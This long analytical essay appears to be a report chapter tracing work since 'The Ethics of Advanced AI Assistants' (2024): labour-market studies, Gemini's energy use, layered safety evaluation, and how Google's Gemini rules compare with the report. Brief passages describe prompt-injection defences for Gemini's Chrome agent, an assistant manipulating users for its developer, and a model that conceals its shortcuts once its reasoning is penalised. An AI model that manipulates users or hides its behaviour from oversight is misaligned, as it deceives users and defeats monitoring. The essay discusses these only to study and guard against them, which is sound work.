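In 2024, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* found no sign that AI had greatly reduced employment. The studies it reviewed mostly suggested that assistants help beginners more than experts. In one study, customer service staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour. The report also predicted that demand for programmers would remain strong.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, give some reason to doubt that optimism. Using US payroll records, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, including customer service and programming, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The earlier studies measured people who already had jobs, so they could not show whether employers would keep hiring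 beginners. An assistant that lets a beginner work like a veteran might make beginners more attractive to employers, or it might let existing staff manage without them.

Payroll records can't prove that AI caused the fall, and results from Denmark are quite different. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. These averages could still hide a drop in hiring among the young. Chatbots also mostly answered questions when both studies began, so the results are weak evidence about assistants that can carry out a whole day's work.

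### Energy, carbon and water

According to the report's chapter on the environment, everyday use of assistants was likely to have at least as much impact as training them, because so many people would use them. More efficient models and cleaner electricity would probably offset some of the growth in that impact. The chapter also recommended that developers publish their energy use. Google published figures for its Gemini app in August 2025. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* estimated that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, caused 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide emissions and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops.

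Google's estimate covered the working AI chips, ordinary processors and memory, machines kept idle in case demand surged, and overheads such as cooling. Counting only the busy chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours. Google reported that energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. The 2024 chapter cites a trial of the open model BLOOM that produced 340 kilograms of carbon dioxide over 230,000 queries, or about 1.5 grams each. That is some 50 times Google's emissions figure, though BLOOM ran on a small scale and the two calculations account for electricity differently.

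Critics including Shaolei Ren, who studies AI's water use at the University of California, Riverside, objected to what Google left out. The water figure includes data centre cooling but not the water that power stations use to generate the electricity. The carbon figure is reduced to account for clean energy Google buys, even where the local grid burns gas. Both choices lower the published numbers. The estimate also excludes training, images and video.

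A median is also the wrong figure for calculating total energy use, because a few very long requests can use much of the energy without changing it. If a billion people each sent ten prompts a day and every prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, the average demand would be 100 megawatts, but the actual demand depends on the mean energy per prompt and the number of prompts, and Google gave neither. If each prompt uses less energy, people may also send more of them, a rebound effect that the 2024 chapter discusses. Google's data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, across all its services. A figure per prompt also suits a chatbot better than an assistant, since booking a table can take dozens of calls to the model, while a simple question takes one. Energy per completed task would be a fairer measure, including the energy used to hold and cancel the spare tables.

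## Evaluating an assistant at three levels

An evaluation depends heavily on what someone decides to measure, such as energy per prompt or energy per completed task. In the 2024 report's chapter on evaluation, Laura Weidinger and nine colleagues explain how to choose what to measure. They concede that tests for most of the report's concerns are either missing or too narrow.

"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" defines an evaluation as an assessment of what a system can do, how consistently it behaves in new situations, and how it affects people and institutions. Engineers run some tests repeatedly during development and keep the changes that raise the score. Companies, regulators and users also rely on the results to decide whether an assistant is good enough to release or to use for a particular job.

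### From a concern to a verdict

The chapter's procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a target, such as the risk that an assistant misleads its user.
2. Turn the target into a test that produces something observable. Researchers call this "operationalising" it.
3. Judge the result against a threshold for what is good, fair or safe enough.

An evaluator testing for misinformation, for example, could count an assistant's false statements, measure how often users believe them, or track how far they spread as more people use assistants. These tests are all reasonable, but they may rank two assistants differently.

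Every step of an evaluation involves a value judgement. Choosing one target means neglecting others, and evaluators have to weigh different mistakes against each other, such as missing a heart attack and sending a healthy person to hospital. The threshold for acceptable performance depends on the use, since an error rate that is harmless in a tool for writing fiction could be unacceptable in one that summarises the news. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) argues that thresholds are legitimate only if they come from suitable institutions or processes, such as expert groups, democratic bodies or deliberation that includes the people affected.

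Neither the chapter nor the 2023 paper gives thresholds, so anyone judging an assistant today has to set their own, preferably in writing before seeing the results.

### The three layers

The chapter takes its framework from the 2023 paper, which borrows from safety engineering. Engineers in hazardous industries used to test each component of a process separately and judge the whole process by the combined results. That worked badly once people and software began to interact in ways nobody could fully list, so engineers started to study whole systems. Weidinger and colleagues want AI researchers to make the same change.

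| Layer | What it measures | Main methods | Who is chiefly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model's outputs, and components such as its training data | Benchmarks (fixed tasks with a set way of scoring), human raters, deliberate attempts to provoke failures | The company that builds the model |
| Human interaction | Effects on the person using the assistant | Experiments, user research, monitoring of real use | The company that builds the product |
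| Broader systems | Effects on society, the economy and the environment | Pilot releases, impact assessments, forecasts | Governments and other outside bodies |

Evaluators can work on all three layers at once. An economist can forecast an assistant's effect on jobs before its release by studying similar technologies. Capability tests can also give early warning of wider effects. If a model performs worse in some languages, for instance, speakers of those languages will probably benefit less from the assistant.

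The chapter illustrates the division of responsibility with a cloud company that offers a model for answering questions in education. The company should test both the model and the way people are likely to use it. If another firm adapts the model and sells it to students, it must check that the finished assistant works and is safe for them.

Google builds both the Gemini models and the Gemini app, so by this reasoning it is chiefly responsible for the first two rows of the table. Responsibility for the last row is harder to assign. Public bodies may know more about labour markets or public health, but the company has the records of what people do with its assistant. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that this access puts product developers in a key position to study systemic effects. A regulator investigating whether assistants were hoarding restaurant tables would need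 data from the assistants' developers or the booking sites. Outsiders can take the main responsibility for the last row only if companies share such data.

### Two medical assistants

Evaluations at different levels can give different results. In a hypothetical example, assistants A and B each answer a million medical questions a day. A makes fewer mistakes, but it states them so confidently that users usually believe them. B shows its sources and marks uncertain answers, so users catch most of its mistakes.

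| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered wrongly | 5% | 8% |
| Wrong answers that users believe | 80% | 30% |
| Questions on which users are misled | 4% | 2.4% |
| Misled users per day, at one question each | 40,000 | 24,000 |

The third row is the product of the first two: $0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.04$ for A and $0.08 \times 0.30 = 0.024$ for B. A is more capable, but it misleads 16,000 more people a day. Its developer could match B by cutting the error rate to 3%, or by presenting answers so that users believed only 48% of the wrong ones. A benchmark that counts errors would detect only the first improvement.

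B isn't necessarily the better assistant, though, because its users may also doubt correct answers. If they believe 60% of B's correct answers, while A's users believe 95% of A's, then A correctly informs 902,500 people a day and B only 552,000. Assuming that leaving someone unconvinced does neither good nor harm, B is preferable only if misleading one person does at least 22 times as much harm as informing one person does good. That could well be true of questions about drug doses, but probably not of questions about how long a cold lasts. An evaluator whose only target was "users misled" would choose B without weighing this tradeoff.

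The broader layer could change the verdict again. If the 40,000 wrong answers that A's users believe each day cover thousands of subjects, most of the harm falls on those users. But if many of the answers recommend the same unsuitable medicine, pharmacies may run out, and patients who need it will go without. This is a realistic worry because all of A's users consult the same model.

### The evaluation gap

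Companies mostly publish tests of capability. For their 2023 paper, Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations they knew of, up to 10 October 2023, that researchers had applied to generative AI (systems that produce new text, images, sound or video). Of these evaluations, 85.6% tested capability, 9.1% tested human interaction and 5.3% tested systemic impact (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023, *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*).

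This shortage of tests in context is one of three gaps the paper describes. Another is in the types of output tested, as three quarters of the evaluations covered text, only four covered audio, and the team found none for video. The third is in the risks tested, as few evaluations covered threats to people's autonomy, leaks of private or dangerous information, or social and environmental harm.

Even well-studied risks had patchy coverage. The team found 83 evaluations of how AI systems represent different groups of people, but 60 covered only text, and 17% dealt with links between two genders and various occupations. Tests for discrimination often ignored age, disability, religion, nationality and social class.

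*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with a more systematic search. It found more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023, and the same three gaps. By then there were 95 tests of representation and toxic language, 23% of which measured bias through gender and occupation.

They also traced how this narrow test became common. Researchers designed the Winogender and WinoBias benchmarks to study how language models work out whom a pronoun refers to. Other teams then reused them as general tests of bias, and teams working on image generators built new tests around the same idea. Reuse saves work, especially close to a product launch, but a test that makes sense for studying pronouns is a poor summary of discrimination.

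*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites the later review for figures of under 6% of tests for human interaction and under 10% for broader context. In the 2023 figures, human interaction had the larger share of the two. Both sets of figures place the large majority of tests at the capability layer, but neither reliably shows which of the other two layers researchers neglect more.

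Counting tests also gives a benchmark that runs in an afternoon the same weight as an experiment with thousands of people, so some of the imbalance reflects how much easier benchmarks are to produce. The reviews could include only published work, and companies rarely disclose their user testing. Rauh and colleagues also searched only in English. The zeros are more informative than the percentages, because if a thorough search finds no test for harm in AI-generated video, a developer who wants to check for it probably has to invent one.

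### How Google DeepMind tested Gemini

*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind evaluated its early Gemini models, chiefly Gemini Ultra. To choose what to evaluate, the company combined forecasts of possible harm with its experience of earlier releases, which suggested that people would ask about medicine, employment and current affairs. It then wrote rules for the model on subjects such as child safety, hate speech and factual accuracy, as it had done for Sparrow.

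The company separated two kinds of test. Engineers used development evaluations to track how successive versions of the model were doing. The company used assurance evaluations, with prompts the engineers had not seen, to help decide whether to release it. One reason for the separation is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Another is that published test questions can end up in a model's training data, in which case a high score may reflect memorization.

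The Responsibility and Safety Council, a panel of senior staff, met before the assurance results came in to learn how to interpret them. Human testers tried to provoke unsafe answers and changed tactics as the conversation went on. Outside organisations ran their own tests. An internal committee reviewed the protections for people who might see disturbing material. These protections included limits on hours, a living wage and the right to opt out.

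Reviewers of early models that could interpret pictures also found that existing methods did not measure bias well across combinations of images and text, so the evaluators adopted better methods and developed new ones. Some tests of this kind show the model a photograph and ask, for example, what level of education the person has. A photograph doesn't usually show this, so a confident reply suggests that the model is relying on a stereotype.

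Nearly all of this testing took place at the capability layer. The company chose to measure early signs of harm in the model's outputs, and the paper leaves later testing largely to product teams. It endorses experiments on users and notes that several leading laboratories had run some, but it describes none that measured Gemini's effect on its users. It explains how Google DeepMind organised its testing but gives no scores, so readers cannot tell how well Gemini did.

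The testers had some independence from the engineers, but it was limited because both worked for the company that wanted to release the model. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues had argued that evaluation by independent bodies was necessary in addition to a developer's own. They also wanted results to have consequences, up to delaying a release or withdrawing a product. The 2024 paper says that evaluation results influence development and safety policy, but gives no example of a result stopping a launch.

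### Learning from cars and vaccines

The 2025 paper has authors from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face and three American universities. They say that many questions about safety in real use have no valid and reliable evaluation yet, and they look to older industries for ways to build some.

One lesson is to keep testing after release, because reports of problems can expose harms that laboratory tests did not predict. Reports from doctors and patients to a US database of suspected vaccine side effects helped reveal that Covid-19 vaccination could cause inflammation of the heart muscle. The discovery led to a warning and a change in dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

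Another lesson is to revise what counts as safe. The car industry at first blamed drivers for accidents, and the response was licences and laws against drink-driving. When deaths kept rising, attention turned to how well a car protected the people inside it and later, in Europe, to how it affected pedestrians and cyclists. An AI developer might similarly discover after release that its assistant writes working code that users misunderstand and misapply. It could then test both whether the code runs and whether people can understand it.

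The paper also argues that improvements like these need permanent institutions. In the United States, federal agencies test cars and can have defective ones recalled. In the early twentieth century, government chemists ran long experiments on food additives that no single researcher could have matched.

The comparison has limits, some of which the paper discusses. A vaccine has a defined purpose, while an assistant may help with tasks as different as a tax return and a divorce. The same request can produce different answers on different days, and a user's relationship with the assistant may change over months. Incident reports are also harder to gather, because a doctor can diagnose an inflamed heart, but someone misled by an assistant usually doesn't know it and so has nothing to report.

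### What tests can't settle

Cost is the most ordinary obstacle. Running HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford University, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees, even though two companies waived theirs, and took 20,000 hours on specialised chips. Studies of human interaction also need participants, experimental skill and ethical review. The 2024 chapter suggests giving the work to the user-testing teams that most product companies already have. This is a sensible way to save money, provided those teams can report harm as freely as they report usability problems.

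Invalid measures are a deeper problem, because an evaluator can spend the money and still learn little. One benchmark for harmful stereotypes checked whether models associated certain pairs of words, and critics found that the pairs included a harmless one, "Norwegian" and "salmon". A model can also do well on one benchmark and badly on another meant to measure the same thing. Combining many tests into a single score may hide the faulty ones.

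Some researchers give models psychological tests designed for people, such as tests of empathy. According to the chapter, the results may not mean much, because these tests assume a human mind and the answers may have been in the model's training data.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists have long faced, and that AI researchers should borrow their methods. A social scientist who wants to measure a contested concept such as fairness first defines it, which lets others object to the definition before anyone collects data. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, think evaluators often skip this step because it is slow and demanding. They built two AI tools to draft such definitions and a worksheet for checking the drafts. These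 could make the work faster and easier, but people would still have to decide whose definition to use.

Other things can be measured but perhaps shouldn't be. To find out whether an assistant serves gay or disabled users as well as others, an evaluator has to know which users are gay or disabled, and collecting that information may expose them to harm. Tracking users' well-being can also invade their privacy, and repeated studies may burden the communities that an assistant already serves worst. The chapter gives no method for deciding when the knowledge is worth the intrusion. Recruiting volunteers who know the study's purpose would avoid some of these problems, though volunteers may differ from other users.

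Finally, evaluators can't test for failures they haven't imagined. The chapter warns that people will use assistants in ways their designers never planned, and may become attached to one built for office work. It suggests mapping the steps that different users might take with a product, starting with risky areas such as medicine and law. Harms that develop slowly are still easy to miss. The 2023 paper gives the example of social media and eating disorders among teenagers, a link that people suspected for years before there was evidence. The chapter therefore recommends that companies log accidents, offer redress to people who are harmed, and design assistants so that parts of them can be corrected or withdrawn.

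### Whether the gap has narrowed

Lawmakers have begun to rely on evaluations before the methods are ready. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) reports that the EU, the UK and the US were building evaluations into policy, and that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to evaluate "systemic risks". Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) warns that policymakers and companies overestimate how many good tests exist and underestimate how long it takes to develop more. Apollo tests models for developers and focuses on the safety of the most advanced ones, so its "gap" is narrower than Google DeepMind's. Its warning suggests that even the capability layer, where most tests are, has too few good ones.

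Critics also point out that a test can involve people without testing how they interact with an assistant. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) discusses a Google evaluation in which experts judged whether two versions of Gemini could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The test could not show whether a person with harmful aims would achieve more with Gemini's help than without it, because the experts only graded the answers, much as in a benchmark, and nobody tried to use them.

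Better capability can make a system safer or more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) compares GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-2. GPT-5 is the better chemistry tutor, but for the same reason it could give more help to someone designing a weapon, and a chemistry knowledge score doesn't separate the two uses.

The gap has narrowed most at the human interaction layer, where researchers now have methods that were rare in 2023. They have run randomised trials on dependence, sycophancy and manipulation with thousands of participants, and Google DeepMind ran several of these trials. Ibrahim and colleagues showed that using a simulated user makes it practical to test several models for human-like behaviour over long conversations.

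There is less evidence that developers routinely use such methods. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) finds that most safety tests still judge single replies to prompts that researchers wrote. Tests with human participants or longer conversations tend to assume a malicious user, so they are a poor guide to what happens to lonely or trusting users. The paper describes work with real chat logs and simulated users as small but growing. Google's study of manipulation by Gemini 3 Pro shows that a developer can include an experiment on people when it tests a new model's safety.

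Since the original count, assistants have also begun to carry out long tasks, remember earlier sessions and deal with other agents, all of which calls for new tests. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) maps a selection of evaluations in which AI systems act over many steps. Those involving tools or simulated environments mostly measure whether the system finished the task and how efficiently. There has been much less work on safety, alignment, social competence or recovery from mistakes in systems that combine several kinds of interaction and change over time. According to the paper, errors in such systems can build up across sessions. An assistant that records the wrong allergy on Monday might order the wrong meal all week, and a test that starts afresh for each task would count only one failure.

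Progress has been slowest on broader systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists AI's effects on social, economic and political structures among the subjects safety assessments should cover, which shows the idea has spread well beyond Google DeepMind. Economists have since used payroll records to study jobs, and researchers have simulated groups of competing agents. But the payroll studies measure the effects of AI in general, and the simulations use invented settings. A regulator couldn't use either to work out how much of a fall in hiring, or a shortage of restaurant tables, is due to one company's assistant.

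## How Google's rules for Gemini compare with the report

Google has published several sets of rules for Gemini. Some of them closely resemble what its own researchers recommended in 2024, but it is hard to tell whether the research is the reason.

### What would show influence

Similarities between Google's rules and the report are weak evidence that the report influenced them, because developers who face the same problems often settle on the same rules. In 2022, two years before the report, DeepMind had already barred its Sparrow chatbot from claiming to have feelings or be human. Rival companies' practices also overlap with Google's. For example, Elon Musk's company xAI assesses its models for "harmful manipulation", according to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

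A rule from 2023 can't have come from the report, which was published in April 2024. The report may have influenced later rules, but so may many other events since then, including lawsuits against AI companies and new European rules.

Shared authors are somewhat better evidence that the research influenced a rule, because people who worked on both at least had the opportunity to put their recommendation into the rule. A citation in a product document is stronger evidence, because it shows that whoever wrote the document had the research in mind, if only when explaining the decision. The best evidence would be a specific statement from someone involved that Google did something because of the research.

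Bayes' rule shows how much these kinds of evidence differ. If $I$ means that the research influenced a rule and $E$ is a piece of evidence, then

$$\frac{P(I\mid E)}{P(\text{not }I\mid E)}=\frac{P(I)}{P(\text{not }I)}\times\frac{P(E\mid I)}{P(E\mid \text{not }I)}.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader starts with a 50% probability that the research influenced a company's rule. If developers would ban AI from posing as a human 95% of the time with the research and 90% of the time without it, finding such a ban raises the probability only to 51%. If a company cites the research for 30% of the rules the research influenced and 1% of its other rules, finding a citation raises the probability from 50% to 97%. Finding no citation lowers it only from 50% to 41%, because companies often don't explain where their rules come from.

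Google's existing practices can also influence its researchers' papers. In April 2025, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through "development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before its release. Weidinger and colleagues use the same two terms in their 2024 paper on how Google DeepMind tests its models. But that paper described what the company already did and came out four days after the report, so the shared terms are not evidence that the report changed anything.

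### Where Google keeps its rules

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* is the nearest thing to a public code of conduct. The undated page lists six kinds of output Gemini should avoid: threats to child safety, help with dangerous activities, gratuitous violence, harmful factual errors, harassment and sexually explicit material. Google says that context matters, such as whether a request is educational or artistic. It also admits that Gemini will sometimes break the guidelines, because a language model can answer the same request in many ways.

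Google's stated goal is for Gemini to be "maximally helpful to users" while avoiding harm and offence. This is close to the helpful, honest and harmless standard of 2021, which Gabriel and colleagues found too narrow for assistants. All six rules are about what a reply contains, and none covers claims to be human, emotional dependence, manipulation, privacy or favouring Google's own business. Gemini could flatter a lonely user for a year and steer their holiday bookings towards Google's advertisers without breaking any of the rules.

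Google deals with those subjects elsewhere, if at all. Its regular *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, describes how it develops AI responsibly. Two executives, Jones Bell and Richardson (2026), described protections for users' mental health in *An update on our mental health work*. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is Google's policy on severe risks.

Google also publishes model cards, which are short summaries of how it designed and tested each model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists dozens of them, but none for the Gemini app or for Spark, the agent inside it. The cards cover technical matters such as architecture. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for instance, states that the model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of input. Someone judging an assistant also needs to know about its memory, its default settings and the apps it can control, which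 are part of the product rather than the model.

Google has not always published the cards on time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations, but, as Fortune reported, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro the following spring without a card. It has since done better. The card for Gemini 4 Argon is dated 13 October 2026, the same day as Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), the company's post about that model's safety.

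The table matches nine things the 2024 report asked for with Google's nearest rule.

| What the report asked for | Google's nearest rule for Gemini | Date | Evidence that the research lay behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify as AI and claim no feelings | For minors, no claim to be human or to have human attributes | In place by April 2026 | Weak: a close match, but Sparrow had similar rules in 2022 |
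| Avoid creating emotional dependence | For minors, no language that simulates intimacy or expresses needs | In place by April 2026 | Weak to moderate: an unusually close match, with no citation |
| Protect vulnerable users, for instance by age | Stricter safeguards for users under 18 | In place by February 2026 | Weak: outside critics wanted the same |
| Detect and limit manipulation | A capability threshold, with experiments on people | September 2025 | Strong for the method: Google cites its researchers' 2024 paper |
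| Check with the user before doing something unusual | In Chrome, the user confirms payments, purchases, social media posts and the use of login details | In place by February 2026 | Weak: security is reason enough |
| Agree norms for what assistants share | Users choose which apps to connect, can chat without personalisation and can have their activity deleted automatically | In place by February 2026 | Weak: these are common privacy controls |
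| Let outsiders test the system | Independent groups test new models | In place by November 2025 | Weak: other leading developers do this too |
| Share incident reports with other developers and regulators | Google responds to and reports incidents that involve severe risks | April 2026 | Weak: a general provision with no link to the research |
| Give the public a say in the rules | None, though Google consults experts and collects user feedback | – | None |

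### Persona rules for children

The rules about self-presentation and dependence apply to minors. Jones Bell and Richardson write that "persona protections" stop Gemini from acting as a companion to young users, and that other protections keep it from expressing needs. The 2024 report's list of human-like cues includes an assistant that tells its user "I feel lonely when you're not around", which the protections against expressing needs would prevent.

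That is the closest match in wording between the report and any rule for Gemini, but the announcement cites no study. It vaguely attributes Google's mental health work to "research and clinical best practices". It also describes the protections for minors as already existing but gives no start date.

Other events could also explain Google's protections. In September 2025, Common Sense Media's *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated both of Gemini's versions for young people "High Risk", which gave Google a reason to tighten or at least publicise its protections. The same Google announcement introduced a one-touch link to crisis hotlines that stays visible for the rest of a conversation. According to Tech Brew's *Google Gemini beefs up mental health support* (2026), this came a month after the family of a man who died by suicide sued Google.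 The lawsuit is a more obvious cause of the new crisis features than a report from two years earlier, but it explains the persona rules less well because they already existed.

Google promises less for adults in the announcement. It says it has trained Gemini not to agree with or reinforce false beliefs, and to distinguish gently between what a user feels and what is objectively true. This partly meets the report's recommendation to restrict flattery, and Google says in its *Progress Report* that Gemini 3 is less sycophantic than earlier models. But the announcement includes no persona protections for adults, whereas Gabriel and colleagues wanted assistants to "always" identify themselves as AI.

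A company could defend part of this difference, because a rule that protects a 13-year-old might needlessly get in the way of an adult novelist who wants to talk to an invented sailor. It is harder to justify giving an adult who sincerely asks whether they are talking to a person less protection than a teenager gets. Gemini may well answer that question truthfully, but Google's announcement doesn't commit it to doing so, and a user would have to test it to find out. Dependence isn't confined to children either, since the main trials that measured it recruited adults.

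### Confirming actions and handling private information

Gemini can carry out tasks in the Chrome browser, and Google describes four main safeguards for this in its *Progress Report*:

1. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the agent proposes and vetoes any that don't fit what the user wants.
2. "Agent Origin Sets" limit the agent to data related to the task.
3. A classifier checks each page for prompt injection, which means hidden instructions that try to take control of the agent.
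4. The user has to confirm sensitive actions, such as payments.

The AI Agent Index, an outside catalogue of agents and their safeguards hosted at MIT, reports that Google trained an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, to recognise high-stakes actions.

These safeguards cover much of what the 2024 report called for in an assistant that acts for people. The main difference is when the assistant has to ask the user. Gabriel and colleagues wanted it to check before doing anything its user would find surprising, while Google's list covers sensitive actions. In Vallor's example of the 50 bookings under invented names, if the restaurant takes free reservations without a login, nothing on Google's list would clearly require the agent to ask first.

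The critic checks actions against the user's intentions, so it might block the 50 bookings, but only if it detected that the user wouldn't want them. If the user had asked for them, this check would give no reason to block them for the sake of the restaurant or the other diners. In the report's terms, the check accounts for only one of the four parties, the user. Other safeguards may protect third parties, but Google doesn't mention them in its description of the critic.

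The critic resembles the supervisor that Ghalebikesabi and colleagues added to their form-filling assistant in 2024, but it checks whether an action suits the user rather than whether information suits its recipient. Having a second program check the first is also an old idea in computer security, and Google presents these measures as security.

Google's privacy controls leave a similar gap. The Personal Intelligence feature lets Gemini draw on a user's other apps. Users decide whether to connect a new source of data, and they can still have conversations without personalisation. These choices control what information Gemini receives, but the report's privacy chapter was at least as concerned with what an assistant shares with other people.

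The chapter also warned that companies might reuse personal information for their own purposes. In its privacy notice for Gemini, last updated in May 2026, Google says that it uses information from connected apps "to provide and improve Gemini Apps". A user who connects an inbox so that Gemini can find a flight number has knowingly agreed to let Google use their information to provide the service, but probably did not expect Google to use it to improve Gemini, even if they accepted the notice. In some regions, when an adult switches to Gemini, Google may also copy their calling or texting history into Gemini's records, which Google says helps with tasks such as suggesting contacts.

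### The harmful manipulation threshold

The best evidence that the report influenced Google's rules concerns manipulation. Google published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024, a month after the report, and revised it in February 2025. A third version, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers.

The framework depends on "critical capability levels". A model reaches one when its abilities could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google took no precautions. For manipulation, the level concerns a model that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in direct conversation, with harm on a severe scale. Google applies it in roughly this way:

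1. Staff work out how misuse could lead to severe harm, which might be economic, physical or psychological, or might damage democracy.
2. They run "early warning evaluations" on the model, including experiments that measure whether it changes people's minds.
3. They compare the results with an alert threshold, which is meant to warn them before a model reaches the critical level.
4. If the model passes the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts where needed, and plan a response.
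5. If the model has reached the critical level, Google releases it only after judging that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. A "safety case", a structured argument that the model is safe enough, informs that judgement.

In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google writes that it modelled manipulation risks "based on prior work from El-Sayed et al. 2024", the companion paper on persuasive mechanisms, which shares several authors with the 2024 report. The *Progress Report* links to the same paper and describes the threshold as putting that research into practice. King, an executive, writes that the later experiments on people are "the foundation for how we test our models".

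The evidence is weaker on why Google added manipulation as a risk. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most advanced models should assess. Google added its threshold two months later. xAI assesses dangerous capabilities in the same three areas that Google's framework covers under misuse: cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The two rivals are unlikely to have arrived at the same list independently. Most plausibly, regulation or industry discussion helped put manipulation on Google's list, and Google used its own researchers' work to decide how to measure it.

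Google also adopted only part of that work. El-Sayed and colleagues concentrated on harm to people's ability to decide, while Google's framework focuses on harmful outcomes because it is about what a model can cause. The 2024 report also covered the risk that an assistant might manipulate its users for its developer's benefit. Google's framework classes manipulation as misuse, which it defines as harm by "threat actors". That definition covers a propagandist who uses Gemini to deceive voters, but not a version of Gemini that learned in training to make users feel guilty about leaving, however many people it affected.

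If a model has reached a critical level for misuse, Google's decision on whether to release it depends partly on what rival models can do. Google reasons that its own release adds little risk if equally capable models are already available with few safeguards. This makes sense for a propagandist, who can switch to a rival, but less sense for someone who uses Gemini because it came with their phone, since a less safe product elsewhere does nothing to protect them. In April 2026 Google introduced lower "tracked" levels, which bring in precautions earlier, but it did not add one for manipulation.

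Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold, and Google calls both the critical level and its assessment exploratory. The research therefore changed how Google tested the model, but the threshold did not require any change to the model itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a longer section on manipulation, which includes tests by independent outsiders. Its section on safeguards against misuse has parts on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, but none on manipulation.

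### What the researchers say

Gabriel had a good opportunity to claim credit in Google's *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants* (2025), an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry. The Google Workspace team, which makes the company's office software, published an edited version that March and introduced it with a list of Google's new agent products.

He said the report came from almost two years of work on what would follow language models. The team wanted to foresee the consequences and then "reason backwards to make good decisions in the present moment". He and his co-authors asked specialists in privacy, safety and other subjects what their field would look like once agents dealt with each other on people's behalf.

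Discussing the report's conclusions, he said the team had been very clear that AI should not pretend to be human, and that relationships with assistants should support users' long-term health and leave their autonomy intact. But he did not say that these conclusions had changed Gemini. He spoke of "safeguards that we need to build", including some way for an assistant to check in with its user and push back, which suggests he thought much of the work remained.

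Gabriel's silence is only weak evidence against the report having influenced the product, because employees often can't discuss internal decisions and the published interview is shorter than the original conversation. But nobody can cite his account as proof that it did. King makes a much more specific claim, about the tests for manipulation, and she is in a better position to know. She is Google DeepMind's vice president for responsibility and one of the 57 people who signed the 2024 report. The researchers she thanks include Akbulut, El-Sayed and Weidinger, who all wrote chapters of the report.

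### Recommendations without a visible counterpart

The largest omission is public input. Gabriel and colleagues described alignment as a public matter and wanted developers to explore training methods consistent with democratic principles. Google says it developed its content policies with internal and external experts, and it monitors feedback from users and social media. People can use feedback to object to a rule, but that gives them no part in deciding what the rule should be. OpenAI ran a modest survey on its Model Spec, but Google describes nothing like it in the *Progress Report*.

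Google's rules only partly cover incident reporting. The report recommended that developers share what they learned from failures with one another and with regulators. In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google mentions reporting incidents that involve severe risks, and in 2025 it launched a dedicated reward programme for outside researchers who find security flaws in its AI products. Neither arrangement would obviously cover a user who becomes dependent on Gemini, or an agent that tells a colleague about someone's illness. A rival developer could therefore repeat such a mistake without knowing that Google had already made it.

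These documents also contain no plan for users who would suffer if Google withdrew a feature. Gabriel and colleagues asked developers to study how people depend on an assistant and to limit the harm if the service ends. This matters in practice because Google has been replacing its older Google Assistant with Gemini. A blind person who has built a daily routine around the old product could be affected by how Google handles the change.

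The recommendations on groups of assistants have so far led to more research than rules. Google's *Progress Report* describes its researchers' work on markets of AI agents, including proposals for circuit breakers. Google also plans to study AI's social and emotional effects with the UK's AI Security Institute, and links that plan to the paper on socioaffective alignment by Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues. Google has launched open protocols that let agents communicate and make payments, but the Gemini apps did not support these protocols when the AI Agent Index examined them.

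Conversely, some of Google's rules draw little on the report. For example, Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Dragan and Popa explain that a model penalised this way may keep taking shortcuts but stop mentioning them. The 2024 report called in general terms for research on overseeing models, but this rule comes from later work on reading their written reasoning.

### Who decides on a launch

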